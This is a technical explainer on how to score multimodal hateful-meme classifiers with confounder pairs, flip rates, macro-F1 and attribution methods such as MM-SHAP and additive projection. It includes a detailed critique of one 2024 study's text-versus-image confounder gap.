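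An additive model always fails this part. The picture adds the same amount to both captions' scores, so whichever caption scores higher for one picture also scores higher for the other. Random scores would pass a quarter of the time, as *Why is Winoground Hard?* (2022) notes. Thrush and colleagues found that none of the 12 models they tested did much better than chance. These included VisualBERT and UNITER, which use early fusion, so that design doesn't guarantee that a network relates the words to the picture correctly.

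The best results that four kinds of classifier could achieve are as follows:

| Classifier | Text-confounder pairs | Image-confounder pairs | Hateful meme and both confounders | Four-cell set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text-only | 100% | 50%, label never changes | 2 of 3 right | 2 of 4 right |
| Image-only | 50%, label never changes | 100% | 2 of 3 right | 2 of 4 right |
| Additive | 100% | 100% | 3 of 3 right | 3 of 4 right |
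| Combines image and text correctly | 100% | 100% | 3 of 3 right | 4 of 4 right |

Real classifiers do not match any row exactly, and a low score has several possible explanations. A classifier may score 50% on image confounders because it ignores the picture, or because it uses the picture too weakly for its output to cross the threshold. Comparing the two kinds of pair also assumes that the edits are about equally hard to recognise, which may not be true.

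### Flip rate and correct flip rate

Accuracy is the share of individual memes labeled correctly, even when the memes come in pairs. Saha and colleagues report two figures for whole pairs. The flip rate is the share of pairs in which the classifier labels the two memes differently, and the correct flip rate is the share in which it labels both correctly. The difference between these rates is the share of pairs in which the classifier calls the hateful meme harmless and its confounder hateful.

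These rates determine accuracy. Let c be the correct flip rate and w the share of wrong-way flips. A correct flip gives two right labels and a wrong-way flip gives none. In the remaining share, 1 − c − w, both members receive the same label and exactly one is right. The average number of right labels per pair is therefore 2c + (1 − c − w), or 1 + c − w. Dividing by two gives

accuracy = 1/2 + (c − w)/2.

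The 1/2 is what a text-only classifier gets on image confounders for doing nothing with the picture. Suppose another classifier is tested on 100 pairs, with these results:

| Result | Pairs | Memes labelled correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Correct flip | 35 | 70 |
| Same label for both | 60 | 60 |
| Wrong-way flip | 5 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 130 of 200 |

The classifier's accuracy is 65%, but it solved only 35 of the 100 pairs. The same accuracy is possible with anywhere from 30 to 65 pairs solved, depending on the number of wrong-way flips. With no wrong-way flips, the classifier would solve 30 pairs and give the same label before and after the edit on the other 70. With 35 such flips, it would solve 65 pairs and change its label on every pair.

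In Saha and colleagues' study, InternVL3 fine-tuned on labels came close to that lower limit on image confounders from Hateful Memes. Its flip rate was 31.3% and its correct flip rate was 28.8%, so it flipped the wrong way on 2.5% of pairs. By the formula, its accuracy on these pairs was about 63%. It gave both memes the same label in more than two thirds of the pairs.

A model's correct flip rate can rise while its accuracy falls. After Saha and colleagues gave another model, Qwen2.5-VL, further training, it solved more pairs, and its correct flip rate on the image confounders rose from 16.3% to 20.6%. But the model had also become more sensitive to the picture in general. Its total flip rate rose from 18.5% to 30.9%, and wrong-way flips increased from 2.2% to 10.3%. The formula gives an accuracy of 57% before the extra training and 55% after it.

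A classifier that labels each meme by a fair coin toss will, on average, flip correctly on 25% of pairs and the wrong way on another 25%. Its expected accuracy is 50%, the same as that of a text-only classifier on image confounders, but its flip rate is 50% instead of 0. A correct flip rate of 25% may therefore come from random guessing or from a classifier that makes no wrong-way flips and has an accuracy of 62.5%. A paper has to report the flip rate too so that readers can distinguish the two.

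Small differences between correct and wrong-way flips are also weak evidence. Six correct flips and four wrong-way flips in 100 pairs give an accuracy of 51%. The changed image clearly affected some labels, but if each flip were equally likely to be correct or wrong-way, ten flips would split at least this unevenly about three times out of four. The split of 35 and 5 in the earlier example would almost never arise by chance.

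### Why pair scores are stricter

A text-only classifier labels exactly one meme correctly in every image-confounder pair, so its accuracy on these pairs is 50% and its correct flip rate is 0. For any classifier, the correct flip rate is never higher than the accuracy on the same pairs, and the two are equal only if the classifier gives the two memes in every pair different labels. Thrush and colleagues cite a finding by Elazar and others that scoring sentences individually tends to overestimate models on the Winograd Schema Challenge, a test with pairs of nearly identical sentences.

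*NaturalBench* (2024) applies stricter scoring to its yes-or-no questions. Each set contains two pictures and two questions, and the answers alternate as in the tumbleweed table. "Question accuracy" requires the right answer to one question for both pictures, "image accuracy" requires the right answers to both questions about one picture, and "group accuracy" requires all four right answers. Random guessing would score 25% on each of the first two measures and 6.25% on the third. Without access to the pictures, GPT-3.5 did no better than chance in group accuracy, even after training on half of the sets. The same kind of training had let it beat chance by a wide margin on several older tests.

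For memes, the equivalent of group accuracy would score a hateful meme and both its confounders as one unit. Separate rates for text and image confounders cannot replace this score because they don't show whether a classifier solved both pairs for the same meme. Suppose it solves half of the text-confounder pairs and half of the image-confounder pairs. It might have solved both pairs for half of the hateful memes, or never both for the same meme, judging some memes by their words and others by their pictures. The Hateful Memes test set allows only a limited check, because many of its hateful memes lack one or both confounders.

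Pair scores can also separate failures where the model repeats its answer from other failures. *VisualFLIP* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 models on 687 pairs of pictures, with one question per pair and a different correct answer for each picture. Its pair accuracy is the same as the correct flip rate. It also reports a collapse rate, which is the share of pairs with at least one correct answer where the model gave the same answer for both pictures. In the 100-pair example above, 95 pairs have at least one correct answer and 60 of those have repeated labels, so the collapse rate is 63%.

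GPT-4o had a pair accuracy of 23.3% and a collapse rate of 50.6%, while GPT-5.5 had 78.6% and 5.8%. Kimi K2.6 had the lowest collapse rate, 2.9%, but solved only 41.6% of pairs. Many of these questions have more than two possible answers, so a model can change its answer after the edit and still be wrong. But if a meme classifier with two labels gets one member of a pair right and changes its label for the other, it has solved the pair.

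Zhu and colleagues also found that Qwen3.6-Plus's pair accuracy dropped from 80.2% to 49.3% when the edited picture followed the original in the same conversation. The model often repeated its first answer. Testers should therefore show a generative model each meme of a pair in a separate conversation, because its first answer may influence its second.

Stricter scoring doesn't necessarily change which model comes first. *Human Cognitive Benchmarks Reveal Foundational Visual Gaps in MLLMs* (2025) compares grouped scores with single-question scores on two visual tests, and the same models led under both. Plain accuracy may therefore be good enough for choosing between classifiers. It is much less useful for judging how often a classifier responds correctly to a changed picture, since one with 65% accuracy may do so on fewer than a third of the pairs.

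## The experiment that found a gap between text and image confounders

Aggarwal and colleagues published their study in March 2024 in the *Findings* of EACL, a computational linguistics conference. They wanted to know why meme classifiers do badly on memes from outside their training data. They concluded that what a classifier learns about text carries over to memes from a new source, but what it learns about images is specific to the dataset it was trained on. The confounder test was the last of several experiments supporting this conclusion.

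### One classifier and three training sets

The researchers ran the confounder test on a single classifier, built from two existing networks. RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, processes the words, and ResNet processes the image. A small network then combines their features and outputs the label. The paper describes this small network as having 128 layers, but it probably has one layer of 128 units. Because the small network is non-linear, the classifier is not additive and could in principle label all four tumbleweed memes correctly. However, it can relate the words to the picture only in that last step.

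Aggarwal and colleagues trained the classifier separately on three datasets. HarMeme has 3,544 real memes, mostly about Covid-19. Its original labels are "very harmful", "partially harmful" and "harmless", and they merged the first two into "hateful", a common simplification also used in *Improving Multimodal Hateful Meme Detection Exploiting LMM-Generated Knowledge* (2025). MAMI has 10,000 memes, half of them misogynistic, which is what "hateful" means in this dataset. The third dataset is Hateful Memes. The three classifiers therefore use the same two labels but learned different meanings for them. The one trained on MAMI could reasonably call an antisemitic meme harmless, because it learned to detect misogyny.

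The researchers then repeated the training with a caption added to each meme's words. BLIP, a captioning model, wrote these captions from the pictures. They also made an extended version of each confounder set, in which the words are followed by a caption and the names of any celebrities in the picture. Six trained classifiers and two versions of the test give twelve comparisons between image and text confounders. The scores are macro-F1:

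| Training data | Image | Text | Gap | Image, extended | Text, extended | Gap, extended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarMeme | .42 | .45 | .03 | .46 | .44 | −.02 |
| MAMI | .17 | .39 | .22 | .19 | .39 | .20 |
| Hateful Memes | .43 | .75 | .32 | .41 | .72 | .31 |
| HarMeme with captions | .27 | .39 | .12 | .34 | .43 | .09 |
| MAMI with captions | .10 | .34 | .24 | .17 | .42 | .25 |
| Hateful Memes with captions | .33 | .53 | .20 | .35 | .54 | .19 |

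The twelve gaps add up to 2.15, an average of .18, as reported in the paper's abstract. The paper also reports average gaps of .26 for Hateful Memes, .23 for MAMI and .08 for HarMeme, but these averages leave out the extended sets. Including them lowers the HarMeme average to .055 and hardly changes the other two.

The gap is in the same direction in eleven of the twelve comparisons, but these results are not independent, because they all use the same memes and the same classifier design, with only three sources of training data. The size of the gap depends heavily on the source. The paper is unclear about how many memes each set has, but if it is 100, the gap of .03 for HarMeme is about three memes.

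A small gap doesn't show that a classifier uses both inputs well, because the classifier may do poorly on both sets, as the one trained on HarMeme did. Only four of the 24 scores are above .50, all from classifiers trained on Hateful Memes and tested on text confounders. The other 20 are .46 or lower.

### How well classifiers transferred to other datasets

The case for text began with a transfer test. Aggarwal and colleagues trained VisualBERT, UNITER and the RoBERTa–ResNet classifier on each dataset and tested them on all three:

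| Classifier | Trained on | Tested on HarMeme | Tested on MAMI | Tested on Hateful Memes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VisualBERT | HarMeme | .80 | .40 | .48 |
| VisualBERT | MAMI | .39 | .85 | .51 |
| VisualBERT | Hateful Memes | .44 | .60 | .66 |
| UNITER | HarMeme | .79 | .45 | .48 |
| UNITER | MAMI | .47 | .85 | .53 |
| UNITER | Hateful Memes | .57 | .54 | .64 |
| RoBERTa–ResNet | HarMeme | .79 | .40 | .47 |
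| RoBERTa–ResNet | MAMI | .39 | .83 | .45 |
| RoBERTa–ResNet | Hateful Memes | .41 | .49 | .62 |

The average is .76 when the training and test memes come from the same dataset and .47 when they don't. Part of that drop must come from differences in what the datasets label, since a perfect detector of misogyny would still fail a test about Covid-19.

Many of the lower scores are no better than guessing. Suppose a share h of the memes is hateful, and a guesser labels the same share hateful at random. Its precision and recall for the hateful class are both about h, so its F1 for that class is also about h. Its F1 for the harmless class is about 1 − h, so its macro-F1, the average of the two, is about .50 whatever h is. Guessing "hateful" more or less often only lowers the expected score. Thirteen of the 18 scores on unfamiliar datasets are below .50, including all six from the RoBERTa–ResNet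 classifier. These classifiers may still have learned something useful, because a classifier can rank memes well and still get a low macro-F1 if it puts too many of them on one side of the threshold. AUROC would have shown whether they rank memes well, but the paper doesn't report it.

Two of the scores on HarMeme suggest an even simpler explanation. If a classifier gives every meme the same label, and that label is correct for a share s of them, its precision for that class is s and its recall is 1. F1 is then 2s/(1 + s) for that class and 0 for the other, so macro-F1 is s/(1 + s). According to *Demystifying Hateful Content* (2025), the HarMeme test set has 124 harmful and 230 harmless memes. Calling all of them harmless would therefore score .394. VisualBERT scored .393 after training on MAMI, and the RoBERTa–ResNet classifier scored .39. Both may have called nearly every Covid-19 meme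 harmless, which would make sense for a misogyny detector. (The match depends on that count. Aggarwal and colleagues list HarMeme as 26% hateful, and at that share the constant answer would score .42.)

*HateSieve* (2024), which presents another meme classifier, reports better transfer between these datasets. After training on Hateful Memes, its classifier scored an F1 of .69 on the Covid-19 part of HarMeme, compared with .41 to .57 for the three classifiers in Aggarwal and colleagues' study. In the opposite direction, HateSieve scored .64 and the others scored .47 or .48. The papers may not average F1 in the same way, but the difference is large enough to suggest that the weak transfer was partly due to the choice of classifiers.

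### Text-only classifiers did about as well

Aggarwal and colleagues next asked whether classifiers without access to images could match these results on unfamiliar memes. They trained BERT and a support vector machine (SVM), an older and simpler type of classifier, on about 107,000 posts from nine hate speech datasets. They also used Perspective API, an online service that rates the toxicity of text. None of the three had trained on the memes. For the multimodal classifiers, the comparison uses the better of the two possible training sets:

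| Classifier | Input | HarMeme | MAMI | Hateful Memes | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VisualBERT | image and text | .44 | .60 | .51 | .52 |
| UNITER | image and text | .57 | .54 | .53 | .55 |
| RoBERTa–ResNet | image and text | .47 | .45 | .49 | .47 |
| Perspective API | text | .45 | .52 | .49 | .49 |
| BERT | text | .48 | .53 | .52 | .51 |
| SVM | text | .45 | .45 | .41 | .44 |
| Perspective API | text and BLIP caption | .50 | .53 | .53 | .52 |
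| BERT | text and BLIP caption | .51 | .53 | .53 | .52 |
| SVM | text and BLIP caption | .46 | .44 | .43 | .44 |

(The RoBERTa–ResNet row disagrees with the transfer results, where the best scores are .41, .49 and .47. Using those would lower its average only to .46.)

BERT's average of .51 is close to VisualBERT's .52, and the researchers infer that text accounts for most of what transfers. But both scores are near .50, so they may be similar because neither classifier does much better than guessing. Similar scores also don't mean that the classifiers label the same memes the same way, since VisualBERT could be right about one half of the memes and BERT about the other.

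The comparison changes the training data as well as the input. BERT learned from more than ten times as many examples as any of the three meme datasets contains. A more direct test would train the RoBERTa–ResNet classifier on the same memes with the ResNet half removed. If this text-only classifier transferred equally well, that would be good evidence that the images contributed nothing to transfer.

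Some of the results count against the abstract's claim that "only the textual component" lets a classifier generalise. UNITER, which uses images, has the highest average. Adding captions to the text raised Perspective API's score from .49 to .52 and BERT's by about a point. The captions describe the pictures, so some information from the pictures helped on unfamiliar memes, at least when it was put into words.

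### The loss from captions

Adding captions to the RoBERTa–ResNet classifier's training data had the opposite effect. Macro-F1 fell by an average of .02 over 18 comparisons, which covered every combination of training and test dataset, with and without captions in the test data. Aggarwal and colleagues suggest that the neutral descriptions dilute the hateful message in the words, and they count the drop as further evidence that the words matter most.

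Most of that loss occurred when the training and test memes came from the same dataset. The average fall in those cases was about .05, and just over half of the total loss came from the classifier trained and tested on Hateful Memes. When the datasets differed, the average fall was less than .01, so the captions made almost no difference to transfer, which the study was designed to test. A loss would be hard to interpret anyway, because a vague or mistaken caption could hurt a classifier that relied on both inputs equally.

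The loss was larger on the confounder sets. The classifiers trained with captions scored lower on both text and image confounders, in 11 of 12 comparisons and by .08 on average. The Hateful Memes classifier's score on text confounders fell from .75 to .53.

The paper's remaining evidence is an estimate that text contributed 83% to the RoBERTa–ResNet classifier's predictions. Later work also suggests reliance on text. *Robust Harmful Meme Detection under Missing Modalities via Shared Representation Learning* (Breiteneder, Masoudian and colleagues, 2026) reports that existing detectors get worse when the text is missing, as happens when software fails to read the words in a picture. Some of this decline is unavoidable, because even a perfect classifier could not recognise the skunk insult without the sentence. But the researchers also trained a detector that did better without text by making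 more use of the image, so the older detectors had left some visual information unused.

### A text-only classifier would fit the largest gap

A text-only classifier might score the same as the classifier trained on Hateful Memes, which got .43 on image confounders and .75 on text confounders. Suppose both confounder sets consist of complete pairs, so half of the memes in each are hateful. A text-only classifier would give each image confounder the same label as its original. If it called 85% of the original sentences hateful, its macro-F1 on image confounders would be .43. If it also called 35% of the rewritten sentences hateful, its macro-F1 on text confounders would be .75. The HarMeme-trained classifier's .42 on image confounders is also consistent with using only text, since a text-only classifier can score anything from .33 to .50 on such pairs.

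But the MAMI-trained classifier scored .17 on image confounders, far below that minimum. On complete pairs, a macro-F1 of .17 means an accuracy of at most about 21%, so wrong-way flips would outnumber correct flips by nearly 60 in every 100 pairs. Taken literally, the score means that the image strongly affected this classifier, since changing the picture changed its label most of the time, and nearly always in the wrong direction. That is hard to believe, because nothing in a collection of misogynistic memes would teach a classifier to prefer Hitler to Anne Frank so consistently.

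More likely, the sets are not made up of complete, correctly labelled pairs. By the formula for a constant answer, a classifier that called every meme harmless would score .17 on the image set if 20% of its memes were harmless, and .39 on the text set if 64% were. These are exactly the MAMI-trained classifier's scores, so its gap of .22 could arise without any use of text or images. Calling every meme in that image set hateful would score .44, close to the other two classifiers' .42 and .43.

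These shares are hypothetical, but the image set could be 80% hateful if many of the selected sentences were hateful by themselves and the annotators labelled the edited memes accordingly. These shares cannot explain every score, however, because the MAMI-trained classifier with captions scored .10 on the image set, lower than it would have scored by labelling every meme hateful or every meme not hateful.

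The image set could also have the opposite composition and contain only harmless memes, since Aggarwal and colleagues call the confounders "benign" and every score on the set is below .50. Macro-F1 would then be r/(1 + r), where r is the share of memes that the classifier correctly calls harmless. A score of .43 would mean that the Hateful Memes classifier got 75% of the image confounders right, a respectable result. The text set, however, must contain some hateful memes, because a score of .75 would otherwise be impossible, and the paper gives no reason to think that the two sets were put together differently. Still, a score of .43 on the image set could come from a classifier that ignores the picture or from one that usually responds to it correctly.

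Neither the paper nor its appendix gives the share of hateful memes in either set. Aggarwal and colleagues say they have released their code and dataset, and counting the labels there could rule out most of these possibilities.

### Memes the classifier may have trained on

The Hateful Memes classifier scored higher on the text confounders (.75) than on the ordinary Hateful Memes test set (.62), which is surprising because the confounders were designed to be hard. The rewritten sentences may have been easy to recognise as harmless, and the classifier may also have trained on some of the original memes.

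The researchers took most or all of their 100 hateful memes from the Hateful Memes dataset, but they don't specify which split in the text or the appendix. The training set makes up 85% of the dataset, so 100 memes chosen without regard to split would include about 85 that the classifier had been trained to label hateful. If it had memorised a meme's sentence, it would label the original correctly, but it would also wrongly label the image confounder hateful, since that has the same sentence over a new picture. It would be more likely to label the text confounder correctly, because the memorised sentence would be gone. This would produce a large gap between the two types of confounder on memes from the training data, but the gap might not appear on new memes.

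The other two training sets help test whether memorisation explains the gap, because a classifier trained on MAMI, for example, had not learned the test memes. The gap for MAMI was still .22, which suggests that memorisation is not the whole explanation, but the uncertain class balance affects that result most. The gap for HarMeme was only .03. The largest gap therefore comes from the classifier most likely to have trained on the test memes.

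### Recognising a face

The image edits replace one person with another, so the classifier has to know who both people are. A classifier built on ResNet, a general image network, may represent Hitler and Anne Frank only as two people in old photographs. It could then fail on the image confounders even if it relied heavily on the image. Newer systems still had trouble with fine visual distinctions. *Robust Adaptation of Large Multimodal Models for Retrieval Augmented Hateful Meme Detection* (2025) lists subtle visual details among the things its classifier missed.

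The extended sets add the celebrity's name to the text, which partly tests whether recognising the face was the only obstacle with image confounders. The names raised the six scores by just .03 on average, and the score of the Hateful Memes classifier without captions dropped from .43 to .41. If recognising the face had been the only obstacle, the names should have helped a great deal. These classifiers mostly failed to use the names, which may be partly because they had never trained on memes with names attached.

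Because of the names, an image confounder in the extended set also no longer has the same text as its original. One might end in "Adolf Hitler" and the other in "Anne Frank", so a text-only classifier could in principle get both right. The six gaps from the extended set, which make up half of the twelve averaged to get .18, therefore can't be read as a contrast between using text and using images.

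Aggarwal and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one multimodal classifier on the confounders. The weakness may be common among classifiers that combine their inputs late, since *Towards a Robust Framework for Multimodal Hate Detection* (2025) also found that simple fusion had trouble with benign confounders in Hateful Memes. Aggarwal and colleagues found that VisualBERT and UNITER transferred somewhat better, but did not report how they handled the confounders. *Improving Hateful Meme Detection through Retrieval-Guided Contrastive Learning* (2023) reports that another classifier, Hate-CLIPper, did fairly well on a very small sample, labelling 16 of 24 confounder memes correctly, and 20 after a change in its training. That paper does not separate changed images from changed text, so its results do not show whether Hate-CLIPper had the same gap.

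### Did the labels stay the same?

In their introduction, Aggarwal and colleagues write that "the prediction labels remain unchanged" when the image changes. That is a claim about flip rates, but the paper reports only macro-F1 for the confounder sets. Macro-F1 counts how many hateful and harmless memes a classifier labels correctly, without regard to which memes belong together. Here are three ways to score .43 on 100 complete pairs of image confounders:

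| Both called hateful | Both called harmless | Correct flips | Wrong-way flips | Flip rate | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85 | 15 | 0 | 0 | 0% | .43 |
| 70 | 0 | 15 | 15 | 30% | .43 |
| 0 | 0 | 43 | 57 | 100% | .43 |

The classifier in the first row never changes its label, and the one in the last row always does. A real classifier is unlikely to behave like the last one, but it could well behave like the middle one. That classifier responds to the new picture in almost a third of the pairs, and its response is no more likely to be right than wrong.

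The claim about text is better supported. On complete pairs, a macro-F1 of .75 requires an accuracy of at least 75%, so correct flips must outnumber wrong-way flips by at least 50 in every 100 pairs. If the text set consists of complete pairs, the classifier trained on Hateful Memes changed its label correctly for at least half of the rewritten memes. For the image set, a score of .43 on complete pairs means only that correct flips outnumber wrong-way flips by at most about 9 in every 100 pairs. Both kinds of flip could still be common. To find out whether the classifier's labels stayed the same, the researchers would have to match each edited meme with its original and count the changes.

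## Other measures of how much each input matters

The confounder scores from Aggarwal and colleagues don't show whether the classifier's labels changed when the picture changed. Researchers can estimate how much a classifier depends on each input in several other ways, most of which work on ordinary memes. These methods often seem to disagree, partly because they measure different things.

### Classifiers given only one input

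The simplest check is to train one classifier on the words and another on the images, and compare their scores. In 2020, Kiela and colleagues reported a test AUROC of 69.0 for the text-only BERT and 53.7 for the image-only ResNet-152. A second image classifier, built on features from an object detector, reached 57.7. The best multimodal classifier, a VisualBERT first trained on captioned photographs, reached 75.4. (The 84.7% for human annotators is an accuracy, not an AUROC.)

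These figures suggest that the images alone gave little information about the label, but the results depend on the image network. Kiela and colleagues also tested MMBT, which feeds image features into BERT along with the words. Its AUROC was 69.5 with ResNet features, hardly better than BERT alone, and 73.8 with features from the object detector. The classifier in Aggarwal and colleagues' confounder test also used ResNet, so its weakness on changed images may be partly due to ResNet.

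More recent results reverse the order. *Unpacking Hateful Memes*, a 2025 paper on a new meme classifier, includes baselines built on CLIP, a network that OpenAI trained on 400 million image-text pairs to judge how well a text fits an image. *Unpacking Hateful Memes* (2025) reports these AUROCs, averaged over five runs:

| Test memes | CLIP, text only | CLIP, image only |
|---|---|---|
| Hateful Memes | 63.0 | 79.6 |
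| Harm-C (Covid-19) | 86.7 | 92.4 |
| Harm-P (US politics) | 67.9 | 68.5 |

The paper's explanation is that the words are printed on the image and CLIP can read them to some extent, so "image only" would mean the picture and the words together. This is plausible, but the paper doesn't test it. CLIP's text network may also be poor at detecting hate speech, since its 63.0 on Hateful Memes is below the 69.0 that BERT reached in 2020, although on a different selection of test memes. A direct test would erase the words from the images and measure how far the image-only score falls. The tool that Kiela and colleagues used to build the memes could save them in a format that allows this.

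If CLIP reads the words printed on a meme, text confounders are a weaker test than they seem. An image-only classifier scores 50% on text confounders only if the two images are identical, and printing different words on them makes them different. CLIP could then label both memes correctly from the image file alone. Image confounders don't have this problem, because their text is unchanged.

Even with the lettering removed, single-input scores show what a network can learn from one input, not what a multimodal classifier does with both.

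### Shapley values

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payout fairly among players who earned it together. *MM-SHAP* (Parcalabescu and Frank, 2022) treats text tokens (words or parts of words) and square image patches as the players, and the model's score as the payout. The method hides some of these pieces, replacing tokens with a mask symbol and patches with black, and records how the score changes when it reveals one more.

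With n pieces, the Shapley value of piece j is

φ_j = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ val(S and j) − val(S) ]

where S runs over every set of pieces that leaves out j, |S| is the number of pieces in S, and val(S) is the model's score when only those pieces are visible. The first bracket is a weight. The formula gives the average change from revealing j, over all the orders in which one could reveal the pieces. (The version that Parcalabescu and Frank print lacks a division by n, which makes no difference to their final percentages.)

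Suppose a meme has two words, "love" and "smell", and two patches, one showing a skunk and one showing grass. A classifier gives a hatefulness score of 0.1 when everything is hidden. Revealing "smell" adds 0.3, and another 0.4 is added when "smell" and the skunk are both visible. Revealing "love" subtracts 0.1, and revealing the grass has no effect. The score is 0.7 when everything is visible.

The skunk adds 0.4 if "smell" is already visible and nothing if it isn't. "Smell" comes first in half of the possible orders, so the skunk's Shapley value is 0.2. "Smell" gets the other half of the joint effect plus its own 0.3:

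| Piece | Shapley value | Size without sign |
|---|---|---|
| "love" | −0.1 | 0.1 |
| "smell" | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Skunk patch | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Grass patch | 0 | 0 |

The four values add up to 0.6, the difference between the full score and the score with everything hidden. MM-SHAP takes the absolute values and calculates the text's share of their sum. The words account for 0.6 and the patches for 0.2, so the text share is 0.6/0.8, or 75%.

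The exact calculation requires the score for every set of visible pieces, and the number of sets doubles with each added piece. Parcalabescu and Frank therefore use a random sample of sets. They also adjust the number of patches to the length of the text, so that neither input has many more pieces than the other.

### Why a share of attribution is not a share of accuracy

In the example, the text share is 75%, but replacing the skunk with roses lowers the score from 0.7 to 0.3. With a threshold of 0.5, the classifier correctly changes its label to harmless. A classifier can therefore have a high text share and still solve its image-confounder pairs. It can also have a low text share and fail them, because the image's effect on the score counts equally whether it is in the right or wrong direction.

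Parcalabescu and Frank deliberately left accuracy out of their measure. A common alternative is to delete the image and measure how much accuracy falls. This fails when, for example, a model must say whether a picture of a dog matches a caption about a cat. A model that compares the two will correctly answer no, but it will probably also answer no when the picture is missing, so its accuracy doesn't change even though it used the picture. The same problem arises with a harmless meme if the classifier also labels it harmless when the picture is blank.

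Their results show that accuracy can differ sharply between tests while the text share barely changes. On one test of counting, the early-fusion network LXMERT preferred the correct caption to a false one in 69.2% of cases. On a version designed to catch models that favour small numbers, this fell to 42.6%, while the text share went from 47.3% to 46.4%.

Aggarwal and colleagues applied the method to their RoBERTa–ResNet classifier and found an average text share of 83%. After they added captions to the training text, the share fell to 52%, and macro-F1 fell too. They infer that captions made the classifier rely more on the image.

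Their confounder results don't support the idea that this extra focus was useful. The classifiers trained with captions scored lower on image confounders. Although the text share had dropped by 31 points, the average gap between text and image confounders on the ordinary sets stayed at .19, close to the .18 that the paper reports overall.

The 83% may also not be comparable with the percentages in Parcalabescu and Frank. Aggarwal and colleagues' printed formula adds the Shapley values with their signs. In the skunk example, this would make the text share 0.4 out of 0.6, or 67%, where MM-SHAP gives 75%. If one patch raised the score by 0.2 and another lowered it by 0.2, the image's total would be zero and the text share 100%, even though both patches affected the score. Aggarwal and colleagues may have used unsigned values in their code, since they say they followed the earlier method.

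### Removing the interactions

The skunk and the word "smell" had a joint effect of 0.4, which the Shapley calculation split evenly between text and image. Hessel and Lee's additive projection removes such joint effects from a trained model's scores to test whether they improved its accuracy.

The method first pairs every sentence in a test set with every picture and records the model's score for each combination. The new score for a meme is then

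projected score = average for its sentence + average for its picture − average of all combinations

The first average is over all the pictures and the second is over all the sentences. (One equation in the paper has a plus sign before the last term, but the algorithm subtracts it.) Hessel and Lee prove that the result is the closest additive approximation to the model's scores, measured by squared error over all combinations. If accuracy stays the same when this approximation replaces the model's scores, the model did not need interactions between picture and sentence to get those examples right.

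Suppose a classifier gives +1 to the skunk with "love the way you smell today" and −1 to any other combination, and labels a meme hateful if its score is above zero. The test set has the original meme and its two confounders, so one sentence and one picture each appear twice:

| Sentence | Skunk | Roses | Skunk | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "love the way you smell today" | +1 | −1 | +1 | 0.33 |
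| "love the way you smell today" | +1 | −1 | +1 | 0.33 |
| "skunks have a very particular smell" | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Average | 0.33 | −1 | 0.33 | −0.11 |

The three real memes are on the diagonal. The projected score is 0.33 + 0.33 + 0.11 = 0.78 for the original and 0.33 − 1 + 0.11 = −0.56 for each confounder. All three labels stay correct, although this classifier responds only to the combination of image and text. No additive classifier can label all four tumbleweed memes correctly, and the same procedure would reduce each of their scores to zero.

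Hessel and Lee first tested the projection on tasks where interactions between inputs should matter. On their artificial data, it lowered a neural network's accuracy from 99.0% to 53.8%, close to guessing. It lowered LXMERT's accuracy from 70.3% to 40.5% on a balanced set of questions about pictures, and from 60.3% to 41.0% on another. The projected LXMERT still did much better than always giving the most common answer, which scored 23.4% and 18.1%.

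They then looked at seven tasks based on real social media posts, such as judging the sentiment of a tweet or the purpose of an Instagram post. On six of them, the best model that could use interactions lost no more than 0.2 points. On the seventh, which was about how a tweet's words and picture relate, the weighted F1 score fell from 53.4 to 51.0.

Comparing a simple model with a complex one isn't enough to measure how much interactions matter. On one of the sentiment tasks, a linear model, which is additive, had an accuracy of 76.1%, and a model that could multiply text and image features reached 80.9%. The second model still scored 80.7% after the projection removed its interactions, so almost all of its advantage came from using each input better by itself.

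Hateful Memes was not among the seven tasks. Running the projection on its 1,000 test memes would take a million scores, which is manageable, and Hessel and Lee suggest random samples of about 500 examples for larger sets. But the result would not identify a text shortcut. The projection doesn't change the scores of an additive classifier, so it can't distinguish one that uses only the text from one that gives equal weight to the picture, whereas image confounders can.

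### Gradients and blank inputs

A gradient measures how quickly the model's score changes when one of its inputs changes slightly. Adding up the gradients separately for the text and the image, usually after multiplying each gradient by its input, gives a total for each.

Guo, Vishwamitra and colleagues, in *Understanding the Generalizability of Hateful Memes Detection Models Against COVID-19-related Hateful Memes*, used this method on three classifiers that Facebook AI had trained. (Aggarwal and colleagues cite the paper as "Cuo et al.", 2022.) They calculated gradients for 1,340 hateful memes about Covid-19 from Twitter. They also tested the classifiers on memes with a blank image or with no words. The F1 scores here are for the hateful class alone:

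| Classifier | Gradient total, text | Gradient total, image | F1, both inputs | F1, text only | F1, image only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMBT | 114 | 1,064 | .33 | .21 | 0 |
| VisualBERT | 1,379 | 2,354 | .21 | .09 | .02 |
| VisualBERT, trained on captioned photographs | 776 | 1,452 | .05 | .03 | 0 |

The paper reports that images were about twice as important as text to the classifiers. That is roughly the ratio of the combined totals, but the individual ratios are 9.3, 1.7 and 1.9. They also varied widely from meme to meme, with standard deviations larger than the averages.

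The text looks more important when one input is left blank. MMBT's F1 was .21 without the image and 0 without the text. Guo and colleagues conclude that the classifiers pay more attention to the image, but that the text provides more valid information. Both can be true, because an input can strongly affect the score without making the labels more accurate.

The gradients are doubtful evidence of attention, though. A gradient measures only the effect of tiny changes. If one word is enough to push the score to its maximum, slightly weakening that word barely changes the score, so its gradient is close to zero even though deleting the word could reverse the label. The totals also depend on how many numbers represent each input and how large those numbers are, and the printed formula doesn't correct for this.

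A classifier with an F1 of 0 when the text is blank may still use the image when both are present, because even a perfect classifier would miss memes that need both inputs. MMBT's score fell from .33 to .21 when the image was blank, which suggests that it did use the image.

### A causal score from confounders

Miyanishi and Nguyen (2023), in *Causal Intersectionality and Dual Form of Gradient Descent for Multimodal Analysis*, brought confounders back into the measurement. In medicine, researchers estimate the effect of a treatment by comparing treated and untreated patients. Here the "treatment" is the combination of a sentence and a picture that makes a meme hateful, and the confounders are the untreated cases. Their score is

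miATE = score of the hateful meme − score of its image confounder − score of its text confounder

The name stands for "multimodal intersectional average treatment effect". If a classifier gives the skunk meme a hatefulness score of 0.9, the roses meme 0.3 and the remark about skunks 0.2, the result is 0.4 out of a maximum of 1.

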